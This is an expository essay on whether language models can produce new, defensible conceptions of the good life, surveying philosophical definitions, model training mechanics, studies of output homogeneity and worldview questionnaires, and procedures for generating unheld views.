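# Whether language models can generate defensible conceptions of the good that no one yet holds

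## What would count as a new and defensible conception of the good

A conception of the good is an account of what makes a life go well and how the goods in it rank against each other, together with the reasons for believing it. Hedonism, Stoicism and the Christian ideal of a life directed toward God each contain one. Most people hold one without writing it down. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can summarise the famous ones on request. It is harder to say whether they can also produce one that no living person accepts and that an informed critic could not quickly refute. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as new, what counts as defensible and how much one asks of the author.

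### What a conception of the good contains

The American political philosopher John Rawls popularized the term "conception of the good". In *Justice As Fairness* (1985), he says that such a conception normally includes a more or less definite scheme of final ends, meaning things a person wants for their own sake. It also includes attachments to other people, loyalties to groups, and a view of one's relation to the world (religious, philosophical or moral) that makes sense of those ends and attachments.

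Attachments are difficult to include in a machine-written conception of the good, because a text can state ends and a worldview but cannot form relationships. It can only describe the attachments that would matter to someone who lived by it, as a monastic rule can describe brotherhood before the monastery has any monks.

A conception of the good is different from a theory of right action, which tells people what they must or must not do. Consequentialism is a theory of right action that requires whatever brings about the most good overall. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011), the content of any consequentialist view depends on its conception of the good, and if the good is happiness, the view is utilitarianism. Someone can also hold a conception of the good without being a consequentialist. They might think that pleasure is the only thing that makes a life go well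 and still think it wrong to lie to produce more of it. So a model that invents a new rule for distributing happiness has produced a new theory of right action that still relies on an existing conception of the good.

We can divide a conception of the good into four parts: what is good, how goods rank, what to do, and why anyone should believe it. For example, the view that Crisp (2016), in *Theories of Well-being*, calls prudential hedonism holds that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, only pleasure is good, and goods rank by how much of it they bring, so friendship is better than solitude only if it is more pleasant. People should therefore choose the work, friends and habits that will bring the most pleasure over a lifetime, which may mean giving up some pleasure now. To support their view, hedonists often argue that other supposed goods no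 longer seem good once we imagine them pleasing nobody. They must also answer Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about the experience machine, a device that offers a lifetime of delightful but fake experiences and that many people say they would refuse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry presents desire theories and objective list theories as hedonism's main rivals. An objective list names several things, such as knowledge and friendship, that are good for a person whether or not that person wants them. Ten goods can be strictly ranked in 3,628,800 ways, most of which surely nobody holds. A program that printed a ranking at random would probably produce a new one, but that ranking would be of no interest without reasons to support it.

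### Ways for no one to hold a view

A view that nobody has ever stated is the purest case, but no example is possible, because giving one would mean stating the view. Other views have been stated but never believed. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Philosophers have discussed this man for forty years, and nobody seems to have adopted his view. Some views once had believers but no longer do. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions traditions about how to live that have declined, with a pointer to asceticism, though a declining tradition still has believers if even a few hermits follow it. And some views have exactly one believer, the person who thought of them.

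A view counts as unheld here if, as far as anyone knows, no living person accepts it, even if someone has described it. Unheld views include those never stated, those stated but never accepted, and those once held but since abandoned. A view held only by its living author is excluded. A language model's claim to believe a view does not make the view held, whether or not the model believes it, because the definition counts only living people. Abandoned views fit slightly awkwardly, because a model that revives the creed of a dead sect offers something that no one now believes and that could be valuable, but that the sect invented.

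### New to whom, and new in what way

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the introduction to her book on creativity and computing, Margaret Boden calls a surprising and valuable idea P-creative (for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it. She calls it H-creative (for "historical") if, so far as anyone knows, no one has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl deserves credit even though Shakespeare made the comparison first, unless an adult had suggested its component ideas to her in conversation.

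That proviso is awkward for language models, because it is safest to assume that *Macbeth* was in their training data. Outsiders can't easily check, since the companies behind proprietary models usually keep the detailed make-up of that data private, as Barolo (2026) points out in *From Tokens To Agents*. It is more practical to ask whether an idea is new in history, because any such idea must also be new to the model. But an idea can be new in history without being one that nobody holds, and the reverse is also possible. A crank's private religion may be new in history and still have one adherent, while the view of Parfit's Tuesday man is forty years old and has none.

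Boden also sorts creative ideas by how they come about. Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploring means finding something unnoticed inside an existing style of thought, which she calls a conceptual space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) entry repeats her example of Dickens, who described Scrooge with seven adjectives in one phrase, which English grammar had always allowed. Transforming changes the rules of the space, so that people can think what they could not have thought before. Schoenberg dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key, and Lobachevsky dropped Euclid's fifth axiom and got a different geometry.

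Conceptions of the good can be new in each of these ways. Joining a Stoic's self-command to a Romantic's love of intense feeling would be a combination, and if it adds no part of its own it is only a recombination. A hedonist who argues that pleasure one looks forward to should count for more than pleasure that comes as a surprise is exploring hedonism. To transform the space, someone would have to drop an assumption that most existing views share. One candidate is the assumption that what goes well or badly is a single person's life; a view without it might rank goods for pairs of friends, or for lineages. (Some traditions of ancestor worship may already come close to that.)

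Boden's account gives a reason not to rank transformation above the other kinds of creativity and require it of a new conception of the good. Programs that rewrite their own rules already existed when she wrote in 2004, and she thought that making the transformations was the easy part. The image-evolving programs she describes still needed a person to pick out the good pictures in each generation. Combining ideas is also easy, since a machine can join them at random, but a combination is worth considering only if some intelligible path connects its parts.

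Boden makes value part of the definition of creativity and traces many disputes about creativity to disagreements about value. This raises a further problem specific to conceptions of the good, which are themselves claims about what is valuable. A poem or a molecule is at least a different sort of thing from the standard used to judge it. But readers judging whether a conception of the good is valuable will tend to rely on their own conception, so they need a standard they can apply to views they reject.

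### What "defensible" asks for

A conception of the good is defensible if it is coherent, fits the known facts, and can answer the strongest objections raised against it. A reader can find a conception defensible and still decline to live by it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Berys Gaut draws a similar distinction about creative wickedness when he says that a novel instrument of torture can be good as a method of torture without being good.

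Defensibility is a weaker standard than truth, because two conceptions that contradict each other can both be defensible but cannot both be true. Rawls relied on a related distinction when he offered his theory of justice as a basis for agreement among people of different faiths and philosophies, without claiming that it was true. *Justice as fairness* (Rawls, 2001), his later book-length restatement, adds that one can call it unreasonable to enforce a doctrine by law without calling the doctrine incorrect. There is no agreed procedure for finding out which conception of the good is true, so an inquiry that required a language model's conception to be true would never finish.

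Defensibility requires more than consistency. The Tuesday man's preferences contain no contradiction, but they are not defensible because he cannot say why Tuesdays matter. A conception can also fail on the facts. If it ranks solitude first on the ground that solitude lengthens life, it loses that support if solitude shortens life. Besides avoiding contradiction, a coherent conception needs principles that fit judgments about particular cases after some adjustment to both, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

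Because the definition mentions known objections, whether a conception of the good is defensible depends on when it is proposed. A hedonist today has to answer the experience machine objection, which Jeremy Bentham did not have to do when he published his hedonism in 1789.

One reason to look for a conception of the good that no one yet holds is that the views people hold today may not include every reasonable one. Every doctrine was once new. Crisp finds the first statement of hedonism in Plato's *Protagoras*, from the fourth century BCE. Rawls observed that individuals also revise their conceptions, usually slowly but sometimes suddenly. If new views appeared in the past, it would be odd for them to have stopped appearing now.

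A sceptic can reply that people have thought about how to live for a very long time, with strong motives to get it right, and that human nature limits the answers. This argument has some force and should lower expectations. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which argues for building AI that supports human flourishing, cites multi-country research in which some ingredients of a good life, such as social connection, appear as universal patterns. It also stresses that the ingredients can vary with culture, personal development and circumstance. Even if everyone agreed on the ingredients, they could still rank them differently, and people in new circumstances (a working life that ends at forty, say) may want a ranking that nobody had a use for before. A new final good would be much more surprising than a new and well-argued ranking of old ones.

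### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a text, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, developers feed the model trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages, but also from books, academic papers and code. The model predicts the token at each position, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual token more probable. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", a model might give "participants" a probability of 8 per cent, "women" 6 per cent, "students" 3 per cent, and thousands of other tokens smaller amounts. The resulting base model can plausibly continue almost any text, whether a Stoic or a hedonist wrote it.

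Barolo infers that models can reproduce only the patterns in their training data. Even so, they could write new sentences, because an existing pattern can produce new wording, as when Dickens used English grammar to write a new phrase. Barolo also draws the safer inference that models produce common patterns often and rare ones seldom.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main methods: supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human feedback or, in mathematics and programming, from checking whether the answer is correct. Laukkonen and colleagues list methods that affect values more directly, such as having a model criticise its own answers against written principles, or training it toward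 traits like curiosity and honesty. There is no answer key for conceptions of the good, so the reward for them has to come from somebody's preferences or principles.

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) analyses a simplified version of this stage, in which the model maximises an estimated reward while a penalty keeps it close to the base model. Problems of this kind have a neat solution. If the base model gives a possible next token $y$ the probability $p(y)$, the post-trained model gives it a probability proportional to

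$$p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model gives a conventional word 60 per cent and a strange one 0.1 per cent, a ratio of 600 to 1. If the conventional word earns one more unit of reward and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the ratio grows by a factor of $e^2$, to about 4,400 to 1. The strange word is still available, only harder to draw, and a reward that favoured strangeness would push the other way. Real post-training is messier than this, but the picture of reweighting is a useful first approximation.

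When someone uses the model, the software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature, written $\tau$, controls how often it draws unlikely tokens, by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that a temperature of 1 leaves the learned distribution unchanged. In Barolo's example, "participants" is 2.7 times as likely as "students"; at a temperature of 0.5 it becomes 7.1 times as likely, and at 2 only 1.6 times. Higher temperatures make the text more varied but less coherent. They also act on one token at a time, and an unlikely word need not express an unlikely view. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can also draft a position, look for objections and revise it before giving a final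 version.

### Whether the author has to mean it

Some philosophers would stop the inquiry here because they think a program of this kind cannot create anything. Gaut describes someone who accidentally knocks over some paints, which land on a canvas and form a beautiful and original painting. This person was lucky but not creative, and Gaut and several others conclude that creativity requires an agent who acts intentionally. Another argument for this condition is that "creative" is a word of praise, and people do not deserve praise for accidents. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts only a handful of philosophers who endorse the condition, and the psychologists it cites define creativity without mentioning agency.

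Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, want to drop the condition. They take generative AI to lack intentions, and they point out that experts and journalists increasingly call it creative anyway. Part of their evidence is that the phrase "creative AI" appears much more often in books from about 2017, though they concede that some of those writers may have used it to deny that AI can be creative. Their explanation of the paint spill is more persuasive. They argue that people look for a creative ability, meaning an internal organisation that can produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random, and nobody expects the clumsy visitor to do it again. A stated intention is good evidence of such an ability, and so is a record of repeated success.

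Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, requires much more of a creative machine. It must represent the situation in which its output matters, identify what is wrong with that situation, intervene, observe the consequences and revise. A chatbot that writes a philosophy of life for one user and then moves on to the next does not observe the consequences or revise. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, thought that whether computers could "really" be creative was a philosophical question with no clear answer.

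A reader can judge whether a conception of the good is new and defensible without deciding whether its author meant anything by it. The psychologist Teresa Amabile holds that judges of creativity should not need to know where a product came from. Pearson and colleagues object that people do care whether a product was an accident when they call it "creative", and they are probably right about the word. But for arguments, Amabile's rule is correct. If the spilled paint in Gaut's example had dried into a legible proof, a mathematician could check it, and the proof would hold. A reader can likewise check whether a conception of the good is coherent, factually accurate and defensible against objections, and can search the written record for anyone who held it earlier.

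The process still matters when we claim that a model has the ability to generate such views. If a philosopher picked out a single success from ten thousand attempts, it would mostly be evidence of the philosopher's good judgment. The image-evolving programs Boden describes relied on human selection in the same way. Anyone who reports that a model has produced a new conception of the good should therefore also report how many conceptions it produced and who chose among them.

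## What models say about the good when nothing pushes them

When someone asks a language model what makes a life go well, without further instructions, the model gives its default answer. A new conception of the good has to differ from that default, and if most models share roughly the same default, switching to another company's model will not help much. Few studies directly compare models' whole conceptions of the good, so most of the evidence comes from two related tasks, answering questionnaires about the world and writing short creative texts.

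### Eight models and two questionnaires

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave two questionnaires from human psychology to eight models from six companies: two Claude models, two GPT models, and one each from the Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen families. They sent each question separately, so that no model could see its earlier answers, and ran each questionnaire ten times per model. In the baseline condition, they gave the models no role to play.

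One questionnaire has 18 statements about the world in general, such as "Most things in life are kind of boring." Respondents agree or disagree on a six-point scale, and their answers yield scores from 0 to 5 for how good, safe, enticing and alive (animate and purposeful rather than mechanical and indifferent) they take the world to be. The models scored lower on average than an existing sample of 5,171 adults on all four scales, with the largest gap on aliveness, and they differed from each other less than the people did. Claude Opus 5 came close to the human average on every scale except aliveness. The human sample was self-selected and mostly American, so the gap might be different for people from elsewhere.

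Someone who thinks the world is dangerous has more reason to rank security above adventure, though beliefs of this sort do not determine what is worth wanting.

The other questionnaire comes closer to a conception of the good. It has 42 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as human nature, knowledge, morality and the purpose of life, with 119 possible answers. No human results exist for comparison. For 53 of the 119 answers, either every model chose the answer every time or no model ever chose it. The models agreed, for instance, that people are equal and interdependent, that political and economic systems are unjust, that humanity should live in harmony with nature, and that the highest state of consciousness goes beyond the ego. They also agreed that life deserves to be affirmed and not merely endured, which is surprising given their low opinion of the world.

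The figure of 53 slightly overstates the agreement, because a two-option question on which every model picks the same option counts twice, once for the option they all accept and once for the option they all reject. Comparing whole runs avoids this double counting. On average, two runs of the same model differed on 13% of the questions, and runs of two different models differed on 22%. Switching to a competitor's model therefore changed only about nine more answers in a hundred than asking the same model again.

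The models disagree mainly on whether morality has a source beyond human beings, whether tradition is a reliable source of knowledge, whether mechanistic explanations are the most illuminating, whether prayer or ritual can change anything, and whether a community's interests should take priority over an individual's. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both from Chinese companies, put the community first. Two models are too few to attribute this to culture, but the split shows that models can disagree by default about how to rank goods.

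Few of the questions are directly about the good. One, on the most effective paths to well-being, is mostly about means, and its options are science and rational planning, spiritual practice, or both. Another is about what makes a life meaningful, and the respondent can choose any number of nine options without having to rank them: nothing, survival, pleasure, belonging, recognition, power, achievement, self-actualization and self-transcendence. A model with a tenth idea could not have given it as an answer, so a questionnaire like this can show where a model stands among known views but cannot detect a new one.

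### How far prompts move the answers

Lopez-Sola and colleagues then told the models, in a single sentence, that they were an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. These roles barely changed the models' beliefs about how good or safe the world is. On the 42 questions, the tax-evasion role changed the most answers, the ordinary accountant role changed fewer, and the AI agent and philosopher roles changed the fewest. Models told they were philosophers did lean more toward a spiritual view of reality, but the results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to get unusual philosophy out of a model by assigning it that role.

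A longer prompt, of 171 words, had a much larger effect. It set out four principles from contemplative thought (mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care) and shifted more than half of the 119 positions. The models became more inclined to call truth relative and nature conscious, and less inclined to name achievement as a purpose of life, in line with the outlook the prompt expressed. The result shows that a model's defaults are easy to override by supplying a view, in this case one that many people already hold.

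The researchers also had two copies of the same model talk to each other for 60 messages, with instructions to explore anything they liked. Four of the seven models tested this way drifted into meditative and spiritual language within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Among the others, Grok 4.3 spent one conversation following the filings in a court case about a flood, and GPT-4.1 nano went from a myth about a "First Weaver" to advice on making a PDF. After such conversations, the models' survey answers moved toward moral relativism and belief in a conscious nature, much as they had under the contemplative prompt, so several models went from one shared set of views to another.

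### Time as a river

Homogeneity is the tendency of one model, or of different models, to give similar answers to an open question. To test for it, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, picked 100 of them, and sampled 50 answers to each from every one of more than 70 models. They compared the answers by turning each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two embeddings usually runs from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones.

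When a model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues originally wrote that the answers from 25 models formed two primary clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They now describe these more cautiously, as two visually prominent regions of a plot. If there really were only two ideas, a better prompt could not bring out a third, and only retraining the models could add one.

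*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a different set of 15 models and used another language model to label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and there were 33 other, less common comparisons. In 2,150 of the original study's answers, from 43 models, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's was 3.3%.

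This corrects the description but doesn't make the models look very inventive. Five of the 15 models often answered with a list of several metaphors, and many of the rarer comparisons come from those lists. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1%, and 26 of the 37 comparisons did not appear.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to how the original study interpreted its similarity scores. A score of 0.8 means little until we know what score to expect from answers that have not converged. Jiang and colleagues compared against pairs of answers to different requests, which score about 0.1. But a metaphor about time and a paragraph about oxygen would score low whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically scored about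 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas.

The answers still converge somewhat under this stricter comparison, but less than the first comparison suggested. In the original study, 61.2% of same-request pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, even under a sampling method intended to add variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so a high score is only modest evidence that two answers share an idea.

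There is also no good human baseline. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and a group of people asked today might do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but excluded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. They also found that the models' answers about time were among the least varied of those for the 12 topics they tried.

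A metaphor is one line long and needs no defence, so these numbers are only a rough guide to conceptions of the good. An essay on how to live leaves much more room to differ, but developers train models far more deliberately on values than on metaphors.

### How post-training could narrow the answers

Models' answers probably start to narrow before post-training. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that predicting the next token already favours common ways of writing and thinking, so models tend toward mainstream opinions unless asked for others. The next question is how many of a base model's less common answers remain after post-training.

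The Olmo 3 models can help show where in training this variety is lost, because their developers released versions from every stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from each version and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the two finished assistants kept 34% and 38% of the base model's variety. The one that reasons step by step before answering lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, when it learned from example answers written by just two other models. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, it lost 78%.

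On story prompts, this assistant's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A user who reads several such answers may well think they cover a wide range. The loss of variety in meaning came with better stories, which a model judge preferred to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on different sets of example answers, then asked them about topics such as immigration. After training on examples from real chatbot conversations, one Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration, and this probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. When trained on machine-written examples instead, the same model became 15 points more likely to support immigration. Later training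 on human preferences usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard data expressed nearly the same values.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built training sets in which a chosen share of the answers matched one group's majority opinion, such as that of Democrats, and the rest matched the opposing group's. After training, the models' answers to the covered questions were more lopsided than the training set when they answered directly, but stayed close to its mix when they reasoned first. If training tends to shrink a minority's share, this is worrying for views no one yet holds, because they start with hardly any share.

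Human raters add a further pressure. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that raters systematically favour familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias. We can work out its effect from the simplified formula for post-training given earlier, $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, if we let $y$ stand for a whole answer. Suppose the reward $r(y)$ is the answer's quality $q(y)$ plus a familiarity term $a\log p(y)$, which is higher for answers that the base model finds more probable. The post-trained model then gives the answer a probability proportional to

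$$p(y)^{1+a/\lambda}\,e^{q(y)/\lambda}$$

If two answers are equally good but one is 600 times as probable as the other in the base model, then with $\lambda$ at 0.5 and $a$ at 0.25, the exponent is 1.5 and the ratio grows to about 14,700 to 1, even though the raters found nothing wrong with the rarer answer. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), collecting more ratings would not remove the effect, because even a perfect estimate of what raters like includes their preference for conventional answers.

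Reinforcement learning may narrow answers even without biased raters. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the goal of maximising average reward, which a model can meet by repeating one good answer and dropping others that are just as good. How much this matters in practice is less clear. When Olmo's developers skipped the example answers and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the resulting models kept 93% of its variety. Fine-tuning does not always narrow answers either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports models whose answers were more varied than the target, and fine-tuning brought them closer to it.

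There is little evidence on how post-training affects worldviews. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared one base model, Llama 3.1 70B, with the assistant Meta made from it, using only the 18-statement questionnaire. The base model scored within the human range on goodness, safety and aliveness, and just below it on enticingness. The assistant scored significantly lower on goodness, safety and aliveness. The researchers suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in all sorts of requests may come to describe the world as worse and more dangerous.

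That is plausible, and *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) gives it some independent support. It found that safety training in three small open models reduced spiritual belief and moved answers about values away from human ones. But part of the base model's resemblance to people may be an artifact of the scoring. Its answers varied more from run to run, and someone who answered at random would average 2.5 on every scale. If the human range means one standard deviation either side of the average, 2.5 falls inside it for safety and aliveness and only slightly below it for goodness.

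### Getting variety out of the tail

A user can try to draw out the uncommon answers by rewording the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the metaphor request, and all five made the answers more varied by most measures. In one of the strongest, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery that avoids clichés, which more than tripled one measure of the answers' spread, from 13.8 to 44.8. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% under the strongest rewordings.

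The number of different ideas, counted so that common ideas weigh more than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be chance. The proportion of answers that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of those answers may contain a new idea, but others may just be muddled, and the researchers did not test whether the quality of the answers fell.

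Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made at the time of use cannot restore the lost variety on their own. The change they tested was switching off step-by-step reasoning, and they did not try prompts that ask for originality, so their conclusion need not contradict the prompting result. Both findings fit a model that can give more varied answers on request while drawing on much the same stock of ideas.

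Asking the same question repeatedly is a poor way to explore that stock. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) covers prompts whose answers should have been spread evenly over several options. More than 94% of calls returned the same option, although the models could describe the even spread correctly. Zhang and colleagues propose using this ability to remedy the problem by asking the model to list possible answers with their probabilities.

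Models may rarely produce a view that people have long held, so counting how often they produce it can't show whether anyone holds it. Models compare time to a thief far less often than to a river, but English speakers have called time a thief for centuries. Likewise, if a model outputs once in a thousand tries that honour matters more than life, that answer is unusual for the model, but Homer's heroes would have recognised it.

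## Ways a model could reach a view no one holds

When asked for its opinion, a model mostly gives its default view, even if asked again. To get a view no one holds, the user has to give it a procedure that leads away from that default. The model can combine answers to separate questions about value, fill gaps in a grid of possible theories, change one assumption of an existing theory, or generate many candidates and keep those that score best. The first three methods roughly match Boden's three kinds of creativity, and the fourth can use all three.

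### Combining answers

The simplest procedure starts from a list of questions about value, with several possible answers to each. The model picks one answer to each question, then looks for a reason that would lead someone to give all of those answers. If it finds one, it has a candidate conception of the good rather than a set of unconnected answers.

There are a great many ways to complete the form. The worldview questionnaire that Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave to eight models has 42 questions with at least two answers each, so it allows at least

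$$2^{42} = 4{,}398{,}046{,}511{,}104$$

combinations, or about 4.4 trillion. That is over 500 for every person alive. Even if each of the world's eight billion or so people held a different one, more than 99.8% would have no taker. This is also the low estimate. Sixteen of the questions offer more than two answers, and counting those brings the total to about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$. On 13 questions respondents may tick several answers at once, which raises it to roughly $3 \times 10^{24}$.

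It is therefore easy to produce a combination of answers that no one holds, but the number of combinations overstates the number of real alternatives. Many of the questions, such as whether the universe has a design, are not about value. Some differences are trivial. One question lists both "luck" and "chance" among the things that shape a life, and two people who disagree only about that hardly have different conceptions of the good. The answers also constrain each other. Someone who thinks that only matter and energy exist can't easily also believe in a personal god. If only one in a thousand of the 4.4 trillion combinations made sense, 4.4 billion would remain. That is fewer than the number of people, so the count alone would no longer guarantee that at least one sensible combination is unheld.

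It would still be very likely, because people's answers cluster. Suppose that 90% of people give the common answer to each question, independently of their other answers. Then about 100 million people give the common answer to all 42. Each switch to an uncommon answer divides the expected number of people by nine, so a given combination with eight uncommon answers has about two holders on average, and one with nine has about 0.25. Real answers are not independent, so these figures are rough.

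The hard part is finding a reason to hold the drawn answers together. Suppose the answers are that meaning comes from achievement, that people should aim at contentment, and that the past should guide how they live. The first two seem to conflict, but someone who believed that the best achievement is to finish what an earlier generation began could accept all three, since that person inherits an aim and can rest when the work is done. Adding this belief makes the list start to look like a conception of the good. The belief is not one of the questionnaire's 119 answers, so the model would have to supply it.

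Some evidence on how well models do this comes from tasks that are not about the good. *Universe of Thoughts* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2025) turns Boden's three kinds of creativity into step-by-step procedures. In the combining procedure, the model finds an analogous problem in a distant field, solves it, extracts the mechanism that makes the solution work, and applies it to the original problem. The task closest to this topic asked for ways to increase contact between social groups while preserving privacy, inclusivity and safety. Human raters scored the combining procedure's answers 0.56 for creativity, against 0.55 for answers from a single plain prompt to the same model, GPT-4o. Two newer models, included only for reference, scored 0.64 and 0.72, so a better model probably helps more than a better procedure.

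On a separate set of scientific tasks, the procedure often found a useful analogy but left its mechanism out of the final answer. When the researchers made the model keep the mechanism, the average rank of these failed answers improved from 4 to 1.5. A model developing a conception of the good could fail in the same way, writing an interesting connecting thought in its notes but ending with a bland essay about balance.

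### Filling the gaps in a grid

A more systematic method is to build a grid of possible views. Its dimensions could be what is good (pleasure, satisfied desire, knowledge, friendship or achievement), whose life it is good for (a person, a couple, a family or a community), how the parts are combined (by total, average, worst part or best part), and over what time (a moment, a year, a lifetime or several generations). That gives 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 320 cells. Prudential hedonism is in the cell for pleasure, one person, total and lifetime. The model marks the cells whose views someone already holds, picks an empty one, writes out what a person with that view would believe, and argues for it.

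A model could build a view by taking knowledge as the good and judging a family's life over several generations by its least knowledgeable member. The family's life would go better the more that member knew, so teaching the slowest grandchild would matter more than sending the cleverest to university. The view is at least intelligible, and people can argue about its consequences.

Models could already mark the occupied cells in 2024. Noichl's prize-winning essay on automating philosophy, *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, describes a pilot study that used GPT-4o to read 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI. It extracted 6,059 distinct positions and recorded whether each author argued for or against them. A similar map of writing on the good life would show which cells philosophers have defended or attacked, but not what everyone else believes.

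Some cells are empty because the views they describe are silly, and others are duplicates (for one person at one moment, the total, the average, the worst part and the best part are all the same). A deeper problem is that the choice of columns limits what sort of view the grid can produce. It can produce a conception of the good for families only if "whose life" is one of the columns, and working through all 320 cells won't add a missing column.

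### Changing one assumption

A model can go beyond the grid by taking an existing theory, listing its assumptions, dropping or replacing one and working out what follows. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, provides a recent example by a human author. Egoism assumes that any being either is me or is not. Hendrycks makes this a matter of degree, so that an agent with identity $u$ ranks outcomes by

$$S_u = \sum_i c_u(i)\,w(i)$$

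where $w(i)$ is the wellbeing of being $i$ and $c_u(i)$ is the extent to which $i$ carries the pattern of memories, relationships and traits that makes the agent who it is. If $c_u$ is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else, the formula gives egoism. If it is 1 for every sentient creature, it gives utilitarianism. Hendrycks thinks the right setting lies in between. The formula leaves open what wellbeing is, so it is only part of a conception of the good.

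Hendrycks's simplified version calculates $c_u$ by dividing the credit for each piece of the pattern equally among everyone who carries it. Suppose a woman's pattern consists of two equally large memories, one private and one shared with a friend. She gets full credit for the private memory and half for the shared one, so her own weight is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and her friend's is 0.25. If she then tells a stranger the whole story and the stranger remembers it, three people carry the shared memory. The friend's weight drops to one sixth, so the friend's happiness counts for less.

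A defender could accept this, since people do value some secrets because few others know them. They could also change the formula, which Hendrycks says may not be the best one. The theory becomes worth discussing only once somebody has worked through cases like this.

Models tend to stop before working out what a new idea implies. In Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani's version of this procedure, the model separates a problem's fixed requirements from its changeable rules, proposes new rules and solves the problem under them. This method ranked first among those they compared on two design tasks with clear goals, managing traffic on a one-lane bridge and cutting peak electricity demand. It only matched the plain prompt on the social-contact task, where success is harder to define, and this result is more relevant to conceptions of the good. On the scientific tasks, the model typically failed by choosing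 a promising rule change but leaving its consequences out of the final answer. When Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani had the model spell out one consequence first, the average rank of the failed answers improved from 7 to 2.5.

### Starting from an impossibility theorem

It helps to know in advance which assumptions might have to be given up. An impossibility theorem identifies a set of them by proving that several attractive principles cannot all be true. Population ethics, which compares possible populations of different sizes, has many such theorems. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes one by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who showed that every complete ranking of populations entails at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. One is the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of very happy people there is a better, much larger population whose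 lives are barely worth living. Another is that one population can be better than a second of the same size even though everyone in the first is less happy.

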